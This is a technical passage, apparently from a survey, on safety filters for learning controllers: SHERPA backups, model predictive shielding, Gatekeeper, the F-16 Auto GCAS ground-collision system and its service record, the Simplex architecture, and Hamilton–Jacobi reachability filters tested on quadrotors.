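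A single backup policy has to work from everywhere the program might go, and a new vehicle may not have one. *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm, which preceded the Delft group's tile score. The algorithm instead looks for a short backup sequence of commands that works from the current position. Mannucci and colleagues (2018) describe these backups as temporary safety functions. The algorithm needs bounds on the dynamics and a sensor that warns of fatal states nearby.

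At each step, the learning program proposes an action. SHERPA computes the predicted set for that action and checks that it lies entirely in known safe space, meaning states that the system has visited or that its sensor has covered without a warning. It then tests command sequences that start from the predicted set. If one qualifies as a backup, the system takes the proposed action and stores the sequence. Otherwise the program proposes another action. After a fixed number of failed proposals, the system carries out its stored backup and begins again.

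De Buysscher (2021), in *Safe Curriculum Learning For Linear Systems With Unknown Dynamics*, reproduces the definition of a backup from the 2018 article. Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ be the predicted sets after each of the m steps of a command sequence. The sequence is a backup if

- every one of the sets X₁ to Xₘ lies in known safe space, and
- for every state x in the last set Xₘ, there is a visited state p such that x − p lies in the box ε.

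The second requirement is the closeness condition. The box ε is centred on zero and gives a tolerance for each quantity in the state. The backup manoeuvre may also end close to an equilibrium, a state the system can hold indefinitely, such as a hover.

The article illustrates the definition with three candidates, two rejected and one accepted. The numbers below are invented to make the differences concrete. A drone is flying along a corridor whose first 8 m are known to be safe. It hovered at the 5 m mark, flew forwards and is now passing 7 m at 1 m/s. The tolerances are 0.5 m in position and 0.2 m/s in speed.

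| Candidate | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Brake late, then fly back | May reach 8.2 m before returning to the 5 m mark | Rejected: part of a predicted set is outside known safe space |
| Brake now, then fly back briefly | Stays below 7.8 m and ends between 6.2 and 6.6 m, flying backwards at 0.5 m/s | Rejected: ends too far from any visited state |
| Brake now, fly back for longer and stop | Stays below 7.8 m and ends between 4.8 and 5.3 m, at no more than 0.1 m/s | Accepted |

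The drone has already been between 6.2 and 6.6 m, but it was flying forwards. Its speed is part of its state, so it has not visited the states in which the second candidate ends.

Returning to a visited state is useful because the system survived there before. If a drone could return to such a state exactly, it could repeat the same loop for ever. A real backup returns it only approximately. The 2018 article proves that if the return is close enough, and if the loop does not push the controls to their limits, then some control keeps the system safe for ever. The proof assumes that an exact return is possible and does not specify how close the actual return must be, so the article describes the theorem as "of limited practical use", and engineers have to choose the tolerances by trial.

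SHERPA also tightens the tolerances for older states. At each step, it multiplies them by a factor that depends on how hard the controls are working. With a single control, the factor is

(1 − |u − u₀|/r)^λ,

where u is the command, u₀ is the middle of its range, r is half the width of the range and λ is a constant below 1. When the control is centred, the factor is 1. With λ = 0.1 and the control held halfway to its limit, the tolerances shrink by about 7% per step and halve after ten steps. At the limit, the factor is zero, because a control at its limit leaves no room to correct an inexact return.

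### How well SHERPA works

Mannucci and colleagues report that SHERPA avoided dangerous states in a simplified quadrotor simulation. Nunes built his own version for his thesis and had less success. His simulated drone flew in a vertical cross-section of a room 3 m wide and 2 m high, and the program proposed random actions. The drone lasted 148 steps on average without SHERPA, 172 with SHERPA predicting five steps ahead, and 216 with it predicting ten. The first two averages each come from 10,000 runs, so chance can hardly explain the difference between them. The drone still kept hitting the walls, and Nunes found that it usually did so after picking up too much speed for its limited controls to stop it.

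A valid backup at every step would have prevented these crashes, so SHERPA must sometimes have lacked one. A likely point of failure is the end of a backup, when the drone is near a visited state but needs a new backup. SHERPA may not find one if the tolerances are too generous or the search happens to miss it. Nunes's version stopped searching after 40 attempts. A failed search doesn't prove that no backup exists, so SHERPA can also reject safe actions.

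These refusals need not be frequent. In one typical flight, Nunes's drone took 291 ordinary actions and used a backup nine times. But his program had no task beyond staying in the air, so the experiment does not measure how much the interruptions would slow useful work.

Another limitation is the need for bounds on the dynamics, which De Buysscher removed by estimating a model and its uncertainty while the system was running. In a simulation of three masses connected by springs and dampers, the program learned to make the last mass follow a moving target without leaving its safe range. But the first estimate required 5.8 seconds of data, and SHERPA had to stay switched off until then because the program had no knowledge of the dynamics with which to judge whether an action was safe. De Buysscher calls this the method's major drawback, since the system could fail during that time.

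### OptiSHERPA: ranking the actions

Mannucci and colleagues found SHERPA insufficient for systems with more complex dynamics, so they developed OptiSHERPA. Feith (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control*, explains that OptiSHERPA adds both metrics for assessing the safety of all available actions and an evasion strategy based on the controller's current estimate of the state space.

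SHERPA's test only accepts or rejects, so when it rejects every candidate recovery, it doesn't distinguish a nearly adequate one from a hopeless one. The tile controller had the same problem at the edge of its altitude band. A metric still ranks the candidates in that situation.

The closeness condition is also harder to meet for an aircraft than for a drone that can hover. To return to a visited state, the aircraft must match an earlier altitude, pitch angle, angle of attack and pitch rate all at once. This takes time, and the predicted set grows during that time.

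Mannucci and colleagues demonstrated OptiSHERPA on simulated altitude control of a fighter aircraft and concluded that it can handle such systems safely. However, the metrics do not strengthen the theorem. Choosing the best available action is sensible when no backup exists, but it does not guarantee that the action is safe enough.

### Model predictive shielding: simulating the backup first

Model predictive shielding uses a fixed backup policy, as Hans and colleagues did, but replaces the learned safety function with a simulation. When the learning program proposes an action, the shield predicts the next state and simulates the backup policy from there. If the simulated system avoids failure and reaches a region where the backup policy can keep it safe indefinitely, the shield allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it substitutes the backup policy's action.

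Suppose the turbine is at a fuel level of 0.85 and the program proposes raising the fuel again. The shield simulates the increase followed by steady cuts. The reward drops below −1 in the simulation, so the shield cuts the fuel instead.

A state is recoverable if the backup policy succeeds from it. A system that starts in a recoverable state never fails, because the shield keeps it in recoverable states. If the proposed action leads to another recoverable state, the shield allows it. If not, the system takes the first step of a backup that is known to succeed. The next state is then recoverable too, because the rest of that backup succeeds from it.

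Unlike SHERPA's argument, this one does not depend on an unspecified tolerance, but its assumptions are demanding. Either the model must be correct, or the backup must succeed from every state in a predicted set that contains the true state. The final region must also be safe forever. Some later methods use Gaussian processes, a kind of statistical model, to learn the dynamics used in the recovery check.

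However, the shield blocks every action from which its backup would fail, even if a better manoeuvre would succeed. Suppose the turbine's backup cut fuel only at every second step. On the path in the table above, it could recover from a fuel level of 0.75 but not from 0.80, so the shield would block the increase to 0.80. With the faster backup, the turbine could safely have gone up to 0.85, so the slower backup prevents the program from exploring two more steps.

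A fixed backup also ignores the task. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues note in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this often hinders progress. For example, a robot whose backup is an emergency stop halts in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. But engineers can test a few fixed manoeuvres thoroughly, and fighter aircraft already in service use escape manoeuvres of this kind.

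In the dynamic version, a planner chooses the recovery when the shield rejects an action. It searches a few steps ahead for actions that keep the system recoverable and earn a high reward, and it uses the learned policy to estimate rewards beyond that horizon. With the slow turbine backup, the shield would still block raising the fuel from 0.75 to 0.80. But the planner could hold the fuel at 0.75 for another step, which keeps the system recoverable and earns more reward than cutting the fuel. Banerjee and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost through imperfect recoveries, which shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon grows. The fixed backup still determines which states count as recoverable, so planning reduces the reward lost to interventions without enlarging the set of states the program may enter.

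### Gatekeeper: committing to a plan with its backup attached

Model predictive shielding checks one action at a time. Gatekeeper, a method by Devansh Agrawal, Ruichang Chen and Dimitra Panagou, determines how much of a longer plan the system may follow. An ordinary planner proposes a trajectory without having to guarantee its safety. Gatekeeper then builds candidates that follow this trajectory until some switching time and then follow a backup manoeuvre. It simulates the candidates and keeps those that stay in known safe space and end in a region where the system can remain safe. Of these, it commits to the one with the latest switching time.

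A proposed plan for the turbine might raise the fuel ten times, starting from 0.5. Gatekeeper would commit to seven increases followed by steady cuts, since an eighth increase would make recovery impossible. While the turbine carried out this plan, gatekeeper would keep checking new proposals. If none passed, the turbine would follow the current plan through to the final cuts.

Safety again follows step by step because the system always has a complete plan that has passed the check and replaces it only with another that has passed. This requires that the first plan be valid, that the model account for any disturbances, and that known safe space stay safe for as long as the plan relies on it. The last condition matters for robots that discover their surroundings as they move. If a person can step into a corridor that the robot has marked as clear, the robot must include that possibility in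 its map, which leaves less space for its plans.

The backup also limits how fast such a robot can approach unseen space. But the robot sees further as it advances, so gatekeeper will later accept some plans that it rejected earlier. If the only way forward is around a blind corner that the robot cannot inspect from any recoverable state, the robot will never turn that corner.

### Refusing less as the model improves

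Uncertainty about the dynamics also causes refusals, and a program can reduce this uncertainty by learning. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes a program that accepts only policies that are safe given its remaining uncertainty about the dynamics. Among these, it optimistically chooses one aimed at the states predicted to be most informative. It may not reach those states, because its predictions are imperfect, but it still learns about the dynamics along the way.

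The method provably learns the dynamics to any chosen accuracy, subject to noise, in finite time. It stays safe throughout with high probability, without the system being reset to its starting point between trials. A second algorithm optimises for reward and learns the dynamics only as accurately as near-optimal performance requires.

Such learning can reduce the distance that the braking car must keep clear. At 10 m/s, it needs 12.5 m for its backup, full braking. If gentle test stops narrowed the range of b to 4.9–5.1 m/s², 10.2 m would be enough, and the controller could allow actions that it previously had to reject. If the narrower range is wrong, for example on a wet stretch of road, the car has 2.3 m less margin, which it may need.

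## Automatic ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has a fixed backup manoeuvre and continuously checks whether that manoeuvre would still work. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system to stop pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground, which happens when they black out in a hard turn, lose track of which way is up or concentrate too long on a target. Fabara reported in *Keeping the warfighter safe* (2012) that the Air Force had 34 such accidents with F-16s between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

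Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that engineers had put six different warning systems on the F-16 without changing its accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and some warnings came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off. A replacement had to take control of the aircraft without interfering when pilots were flying low on purpose.

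### Checking the recovery against the terrain

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of ground elevations. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on this map, and the program extracts a profile of the highest points ahead. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. While this path clears the profile, the pilot stays in control. As soon as the path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, with the wings producing five times the lift needed for level flight. The autopilot returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain. The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time, or pull harder than the autopilot.

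This check is nearly the same as the one in model predictive shielding, but Auto GCAS simulates the recovery from the present state instead of the next one and relies on a margin to cover the delay before the next check.

The program predicts a whole recovery because altitude alone is a poor guide to danger. Suppose an aircraft dives at a constant speed V, at an angle θ below the horizontal, and pulls up at n g. Before it levels out, it loses a height of

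(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 m/s (720 km/h) and 5 g, this comes to 134 m from a 30° dive and 480 m from a 60° dive. If the aircraft is upside down and takes a second to roll upright, the steeper dive costs about another 173 m.

A single trigger altitude would have to be high enough for the steep dive. A system that took over at 480 m would interrupt a pilot in the 30° dive about 3.5 seconds before a recovery was necessary. Nevertheless, the F-22's engineers replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude, which is simpler, and kept the recovery manoeuvre.

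### Buffers and late action

The program predicts a single recovery path, although the map, the measured position and the aircraft model all contain errors. To allow for these errors without calculating a full predicted set, engineers can add a buffer to the height of the terrain. For example, suppose the map may be up to 10 m too low, the measured altitude up to 5 m too high and the real recovery up to 15 m lower than the predicted one. A buffer of 30 m covers the worst combination, and the program still predicts only one path. However, the buffer may be too small if any of these errors is larger than assumed, and a tower missing from the map could be taller than the buffer.

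A larger buffer also makes the system act earlier. In the 60° dive, the aircraft descends 173 m per second, so a 60 m buffer makes the system take over about 0.35 seconds earlier. In a 10° dive at the same speed, it descends only 35 m per second, and the same buffer makes the system take over 1.7 seconds earlier.

Differences of this size matter to pilots. Burns's team had test pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles and found that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds to impact. The engineers therefore designed the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of reaction time left. Reaction time here must mean the time left to begin a recovery, since the aircraft in the 60° dive descends only 139 m in 0.8 seconds but needs 480 m to pull out. A pilot who is in control would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interrupts deliberate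 flying.

Fabara describes later adjustments to the altitude buffers, path predictions and recoveries that were intended to widen the system's protection and reduce nuisance takeovers. Unnecessary takeovers are dangerous as well as irritating, because a sudden 5 g pull could itself cause an accident. The F-35 was the next fighter to receive the system. Tucker Hamilton, who directed its test force, said in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights* that the first objective was "to do no harm".

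The system acts so late that there is no time for a second attempt, so the recovery has to work almost every time. By the autumn of 2010, the Research Laboratory had recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those tests were representative of real emergencies, they would rule out a failure rate above about 0.18% with 95% confidence.

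### Several escape paths for heavier aircraft

A loaded transport aircraft cannot pull 5 g, and a straight climb may not carry it over a mountain. It may have to turn away, and the best direction depends on the terrain. Two projects at the US Air Force Institute of Technology therefore predicted several escape paths at once. Computing the best possible manoeuvre for each situation would be ideal, but Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, considered this too slow for use in flight.

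Trombetta tested versions with three and five paths on a Learjet, a small business jet, using stored elevation data in place of real mountains. The escape manoeuvres included a straight climb, level turns and climbing turns. *Multi-Path Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for Performance Limited Aircraft* (Gahan, 2019) developed the five-path version further. Its program predicted paths 30 seconds ahead, updated them up to 12.5 times a second and added a 200 ft (61 m) buffer to the terrain.

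Both projects used the same rule. Tᵢ is the time until path i hits the terrain, including any buffer, or infinity if the program predicts no collision.

- If at least one Tᵢ is infinite, the pilot stays in control.
- If every Tᵢ is finite, the autopilot flies the path with the largest Tᵢ.

The table shows how this might work as an aircraft flies up a narrowing valley. The numbers are invented, and "clear" means the program predicts no collision within 30 seconds.

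| Time | Straight climb | Climbing left turn | Climbing right turn | Level left turn | Level right turn | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 22 s | Clear | Clear | 15 s | 19 s | Pilot stays in control |
| 3 s | 19 s | 26 s | Clear | 12 s | 16 s | Pilot stays in control |
| 4 s | 18 s | 25 s | 14 s | 11 s | 15 s | Autopilot flies the climbing left turn |

This rule scores paths by time to impact, but the score has no effect until no clear path remains. Until then, the system applies a pass-or-fail test and treats a path that is clear for 30 seconds the same as any other clear path. The multi-path system therefore ranks its options when none is clear, the same situation in which the Delft tile controller chose at random. It also gives each path one predicted time instead of an average over possible outcomes, so uncertainty cannot make a hazard seem less serious.

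A crash is not yet inevitable when every path fails the test. The program checks the paths against terrain raised by 200 ft, so a path that only just touches the raised terrain should still clear the real ground. A manoeuvre outside the list of five might also work. The safety value function, by contrast, accounts for every possible manoeuvre.

However, time to impact is an imperfect score because it doesn't measure how badly a path fails. In the table, the climbing right turn might clip the top of the buffer above a ridge after 14 seconds but miss the ridge itself by nearly 200 ft. The climbing left turn might hit a mountain after 25 seconds, yet the rule still chooses it. That choice makes sense if the program keeps searching for a safer path during those 25 seconds, but the right turn is safer if the program always completes the manoeuvre it selects. Trombetta recommended that the system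 continue to evaluate the terrain during an escape.

Adding a path can only delay the takeover, because one more option has to fail first. It also increases computing time. Trombetta compared the flight tests with an optimal solution that avoids the terrain using as little control as possible, and concluded that three paths would be enough if all of them included a climb.

In Gahan's flight tests, the predicted paths missed their accuracy target, and the errors over 30 seconds were larger than expected. Small omissions from the model matter in long predictions. For example, a steady 12-knot wind missing from the model would carry an aircraft 185 m off its predicted path in 30 seconds. Even so, at 12.5 updates a second, the aircraft cleared the terrain in every case tested, although it briefly overshot its target climb angle and load. The system did not tend to intervene unnecessarily, and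 Gahan rated the return of control to the pilot as favourable.

Frequent updates help because each prediction starts from the aircraft's actual state, removing the error built up since the last one. They also shorten the delay before a takeover. At 220 knots, one of the test speeds, the aircraft travels 9 m between updates at the highest rate, compared with 113 m if the program updated once a second. The 200 ft buffer allows for the remaining delay while the program finishes its calculations and the manoeuvre begins. A loaded transport responds more slowly than a Learjet, so it may need different settings.

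### The record in service

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an undated count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. The laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives an earlier count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the manufacturer's higher count of 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated those figures as a minimum in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In 2012 the Air Force expected the system to save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the remaining life of the fleet.

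Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easier in some cases than others. In May 2016, a trainee over Arizona passed out while following an instructor through a turn. Thuloweit recounts in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the trainee woke to hear the instructor calling "recover" and saw the ground approaching, but Auto GCAS had already begun the recovery. The first pilot on the list was conscious, diving steeply to fire at a ground target, and helped the recovery by pulling 7 g, so it is harder to be sure what that pilot would have done without the system.

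Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes an F-22 recovery that is not included in the F-16 counts. The jet was diving upside down at about 600 mph. Its version of the software took over at 13,520 ft above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 ft above the ground.

Many aircraft did not have the system when they needed it. Two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in late 2014, soon after installation began, and a pilot whom Auto GCAS saved that year thought it might have prevented both deaths. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers, so engineers had to add digital hardware before installing the software. Taiwan was still waiting when one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, Taiwan then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and new flight software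 has been available for testing since July (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026).

The system reached the F-35 in 2019, beginning with the Air Force's F-35A (Lockheed Martin, 2019). Israel is now buying it for its F-16s, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week.

A fault that disorients the pilot can also disable Auto GCAS, the system designed to rescue disoriented pilots. In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea suffered a partial power failure 11 seconds after take-off. Within half a minute, the pilot lost the main navigation system, the horizon lines on the head-up display and Auto GCAS, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). In thick cloud, with two instruments giving conflicting readings, the pilot could not tell which way was up and ejected 710 ft above the ground.

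Another F-16 crashed in South Korea that December after its satellite and inertial navigation failed in bad weather, according to Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash*. Auto GCAS needs such data to locate the aircraft on its map, so it probably would have helped little.

Auto GCAS also does not account for other aircraft. Midair collisions cause about 24% of F-16 losses, and an automatic pull-up could lead to one. The Research Laboratory has developed a companion system in which nearby aircraft exchange data and jointly select an escape for each aircraft from nine manoeuvres. It worked in flight tests in 2017, but the laboratory later reported that the lack of a suitable data link was delaying its introduction.

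### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of a design called the Simplex architecture. An untrusted controller runs the system most of the time because it performs well, although nobody has proved that it is safe. A monitor switches to a simpler, trusted controller before the system reaches a state from which the trusted controller could not recover. In the F-16, the pilot is the untrusted controller and the recovery autopilot is the trusted one. Runtime assurance is the broader term for methods that check an untrusted controller while it runs, including methods that adjust its actions or blend them with those of a trusted controller.

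Engineers using this design need to show that the monitor and the trusted controller work, and that both keep working when something else fails. The system did not meet the second requirement in the 2023 power failure. Engineers don't need to prove anything about the untrusted controller, which could be a neural network.

The monitor must also decide before the next control step, and predicting every possible outcome in that time can take too long. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) moved most of this work to the design stage. Their delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a planned path. For each version of the trusted controller, they calculated in advance the states from which it could bring the robot back without breaking that limit, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop.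 On the road, the monitor only has to predict the robot's state and check whether it lies in the stored region for the current bend.

Over 81,749 decisions, this took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within the robot's 50-millisecond control step. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and a slower one could still occur, so Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

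Predictions that met the deadline were not necessarily accurate. In a simulation that matched the model exactly, predicting one control step ahead kept the robot within its limit, even when the researchers reversed its steering. They then ran a similar test with the real robot on circular paths.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
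| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The model left out wheel slip, delays in the motors and limits on acceleration. Looking further ahead made the monitor switch earlier, which left room for these errors, much as a terrain buffer does for an aircraft. But Jäger and colleagues found by experiment how far ahead to look. Their proof covers the model, so it does not guarantee that 15 steps would be enough on a different surface.

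They also gave the robot two trusted controllers, a slower one with a wider recovery region and a faster one with a narrower region. As with the five escape paths, the monitor let the untrusted controller keep running as long as at least one backup would work. In simulation, this let the robot stray up to 0.71 m from its path before a takeover, compared with 0.60 m and 0.66 m for the two backups separately. But on the real robot, all three violations at ten steps happened with this pair, when the monitor switched directly to the faster controller.

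In a final test, a neural network that had learned from a human driver steered the robot along an urban route while the monitor checked 12 steps ahead. Over three runs, the trusted controllers took over about once per run, for around a second or less, and the robot was never more than 0.41 m from its path.

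## Reachability analysis: computing the states from which failure can be avoided

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability accounts for every manoeuvre a system could make instead of a fixed list of backups. It computes the safety value function, which gives the smallest future distance to failure under the best control and the worst disturbance. A filter that uses this function can let another controller run without interference until the system is about to enter a state from which no control can guarantee avoiding failure.

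The method suits robots that learn by trial and error, because it works with any learning program. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, 2014) applied it to a real quadrotor. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) extended the theory and reported further flight tests.

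### From distance to value

The calculation begins with a function ℓ(x) that measures how far state x is from failure at this moment. It is positive outside the failure region, zero on its edge and negative inside. For a drone at altitude z in a room 2.8 m high, ℓ is the smaller of z and 2.8 − z, the distances to the floor and the ceiling.

The function ℓ does not depend on speed, so it has the same value for a hovering drone and for one at the same height that is about to hit the floor. The calculation therefore takes the smallest value of ℓ along the system's future trajectory. A trajectory is safe if this minimum is not negative. The safety value V(x) is the highest minimum that the controller can guarantee from state x for every disturbance within the assumed bounds.

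The minimum over a whole trajectory is either the present distance or the smallest of the later ones. Splitting it in this way gives the recursion

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here u is the action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. For each action, the formula finds the worst next value that a permitted disturbance could cause. It then picks the action for which this worst value is highest and compares the result with the present distance. This comparison ensures that safety later cannot make up for a failure now. Because the formula uses the worst disturbance instead of an average, harmless outcomes cannot offset a disastrous one, whereas they could in the Delft tile score.

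A small version of the braking problem shows how this works. A car is a whole number of cells from a wall and has a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it first moves, and then either keeps its speed or brakes. Braking reduces the speed by 1 or 2, depending on the disturbance, but never below zero. The distance ℓ is the number of cells to the wall, and a negative number means that the car has driven into it. The program starts with V = ℓ everywhere and applies the recursion to the whole grid in rounds. For a car four cells from the wall, the values are:

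| Speed | Start (V = ℓ) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

At speed 3, the car's next move takes it to one cell from the wall, so its value after the first round is 1. In the second round, the program looks up the first-round values of the possible next states. If the car keeps its speed, the value is −2. If it brakes, the value is −1 when the speed drops to 2 and 0 when it drops to 1. Braking therefore gives −1 at worst, which is better than −2, so the new value is −1. The third round lowers it to −2, and further rounds change nothing.

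Each round extends the horizon by one step. A controller that stopped after the first round would treat this state as safe. If braking always reduced the speed by 2, the car would stop exactly at the wall and the final value would be 0. The state is in the uncertain zone, and the recursion counts it as unsafe.

Once the values stop changing, every state with V ≥ 0 is safe in the strong sense. Both quantities inside the outer minimum are then at least zero. Since ℓ(x) ≥ 0, the state is not a failure. Since the second quantity is also at least zero, some action leads to another state with V ≥ 0, whichever permitted disturbance occurs. The same reasoning applies to each state that follows, so the controller can avoid failure forever. From any state with V < 0, whatever the controller does, some series of permitted disturbances causes a failure.

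The starting values matter because the recursion has more than one solution. A function that equals −100 everywhere on the car's grid also satisfies it, but would label every state unsafe. Starting from ℓ and working downwards gives the largest solution, which is the correct one.

### The least restrictive filter

A drone moves continuously, so the Berkeley researchers solved a continuous-time version of the recursion, the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. It uses the rate at which V changes along a trajectory instead of the value at the next step. The safest action, u*(x), is the one that makes V rise fastest, or fall most slowly, under the worst disturbance. The filter has two cases:

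- If V(x) > 0, the learning controller's action goes ahead.
- Otherwise, the filter replaces it with u*(x).

Engineers call this filter "least restrictive" because it allows any action while the system is inside the safe region. A grid gives V only approximately, so engineers often switch at a small positive value instead of zero, as Shih, Meier and Rai do in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*.

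In Fisac and colleagues' experiments, the state consisted of altitude and vertical speed, because a separate controller kept the drone steady sideways. Their model of its vertical acceleration was

k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d(x),

where u is the thrust command between 0 and 1, k and k₀ are constants measured on the ground, and d(x) stands for all the forces missing from the model. At first they assumed only that d lay within 1.5 m/s² of zero.

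Suppose full thrust gives such a drone an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² when d is zero. If the drone is falling at 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 m to stop. Under the worst disturbance, the acceleration is only 3.5 m/s² and the drone needs 0.57 m. At an altitude of 0.5 m, ℓ is 0.5 but V is −0.07, so the filter would have had to act earlier.

Fisac and colleagues tested the filter on a drone with a learning controller whose settings all started at zero. The drone never crashed during the test, although the controller began by letting it fall in mid-air. At the edge of the safe region the filter applied full thrust, and the drone levelled out just above the floor. Control then switched rapidly between the filter and the learning controller for a while. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following its target, which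 alternated between altitudes of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. By then the filter intervened only during fast descents.

The interventions slowed the learning, because the program learned little about its own commands while the filter was overriding them. Akametalu and colleagues had already reduced this problem by adding a penalty proportional to −log V(x) to the objective that the learning program minimises. The penalty grows without limit as V approaches zero and hardly changes deep inside the safe region. In a simulation of a cart swinging up a pole on a one-metre track, the program learned faster with the penalty, and the filter intervened less often. The penalty steers the system away from danger, but a badly chosen weight cannot make the system unsafe, because the filter still overrides commands at the edge of the safe region.

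### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

Wide bounds on d shrink the safe region, sometimes to nothing, while bounds that are too narrow invalidate the guarantee. Both studies therefore estimated the bounds from flight data. At each measured state, the program subtracted the model's predicted acceleration from the drone's actual acceleration, which gave a noisy measurement of d.

A Gaussian process extends these measurements to states the drone has not visited. It assumes that the disturbances at two states are more alike the closer the states are, and it returns a mean m(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. Fisac and colleagues used the interval

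m(x) − 1.96σ(x) ≤ d(x) ≤ m(x) + 1.96σ(x),

which contains the true disturbance at any one state with a probability of 95%, if the assumptions of the Gaussian process are right.

If m were −0.3 m/s² and σ were 0.2 m/s² throughout the descent, the worst disturbance in the example above would be −0.69 m/s² instead of −1.5 m/s². The falling drone could then stop within 0.46 m, so V would rise from −0.07 to 0.04 and the state would count as safe. But the 95% applies to each state separately, not to all of them together. If the true disturbance near the floor were −1.2 m/s², the drone would need 0.53 m to stop and would hit the ground.

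### When the data contradict the bounds

Computing a new safe region took about two seconds, even for this simple model, so the drone also needed a quick check between updates. The check depends on the contours of V. A drone in the region where V ≥ 0.3 can leave it only by crossing the contour V = 0.3. The safest action prevents this as long as the disturbance on that contour is within its bounds, though the bounds may be wrong everywhere else. The drone is therefore safe if the bounds hold along at least one contour between zero and the value of V at its current state.

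Akametalu and colleagues used this result to shrink the safe region during flight. They scored each measured disturbance from 1 at the centre of the interval to 0 at its edge, with negative scores outside. With bounds of ±1.5 m/s², a disturbance of 1.4 m/s² scores (1.5 − 1.4)/1.5 ≈ 0.07. When the score fell to 0.1 or below, the filter raised its switching threshold to the current value of V and did not lower it until the program computed a new model.

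Fisac and colleagues replaced the score with a probability. After each measurement, their program recalculates the probability that the true disturbance at the current state lies within the old interval. If this probability falls below a chosen limit, the filter takes over until the probability recovers. Checking a whole contour would support a guarantee for the rest of the flight, but their numerical methods could handle only about 25 points efficiently, so the experiments checked only the current state. This check guarantees, with the chosen probability, that V does not fall at that moment.

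In one of Akametalu and colleagues' tests, the quadrotor started with disturbance bounds a tenth as wide as in an earlier flight. It hit the ground twice without the check. When the check was on, the quadrotor measured disturbances outside the bounds almost immediately, and the threshold kept rising until it reached the part of the grid with the highest value, where it stayed until the program had a better model. Because the bounds were wrong everywhere, no contour met the condition in the proof, so the theory did not guarantee this outcome.

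Fisac and colleagues found that an update could also make the safe region too large. Their first update used only 10 seconds of flight data. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new interval, and the filter repeatedly kept it away from the floor. An update using 20 seconds of data produced a region between the first two in size, and the check did not trigger again.

In their last experiment, they switched on a fan near the floor after about 45 seconds of flight. The drone struck the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it avoided the airflow for the rest of the flight. The fan's effect grew as the drone descended, which left time to detect it. A disturbance that began only a few centimetres above the floor might have left too little room to respond. Both studies report individual flights, so neither gives a crash rate.

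### More dimensions than a grid can hold

The models used in these flights had only two or three state quantities. With 100 grid points for each quantity, two quantities require 10,000 points, four require 100 million and ten require 10²⁰. Storing a four-byte number at every point of the ten-quantity grid would take 400 million terabytes. Shih and colleagues cite a computation that took three days for a system with four quantities, and describe exact computation as intractable for more than five. A full quadrotor model has 12 quantities: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate.

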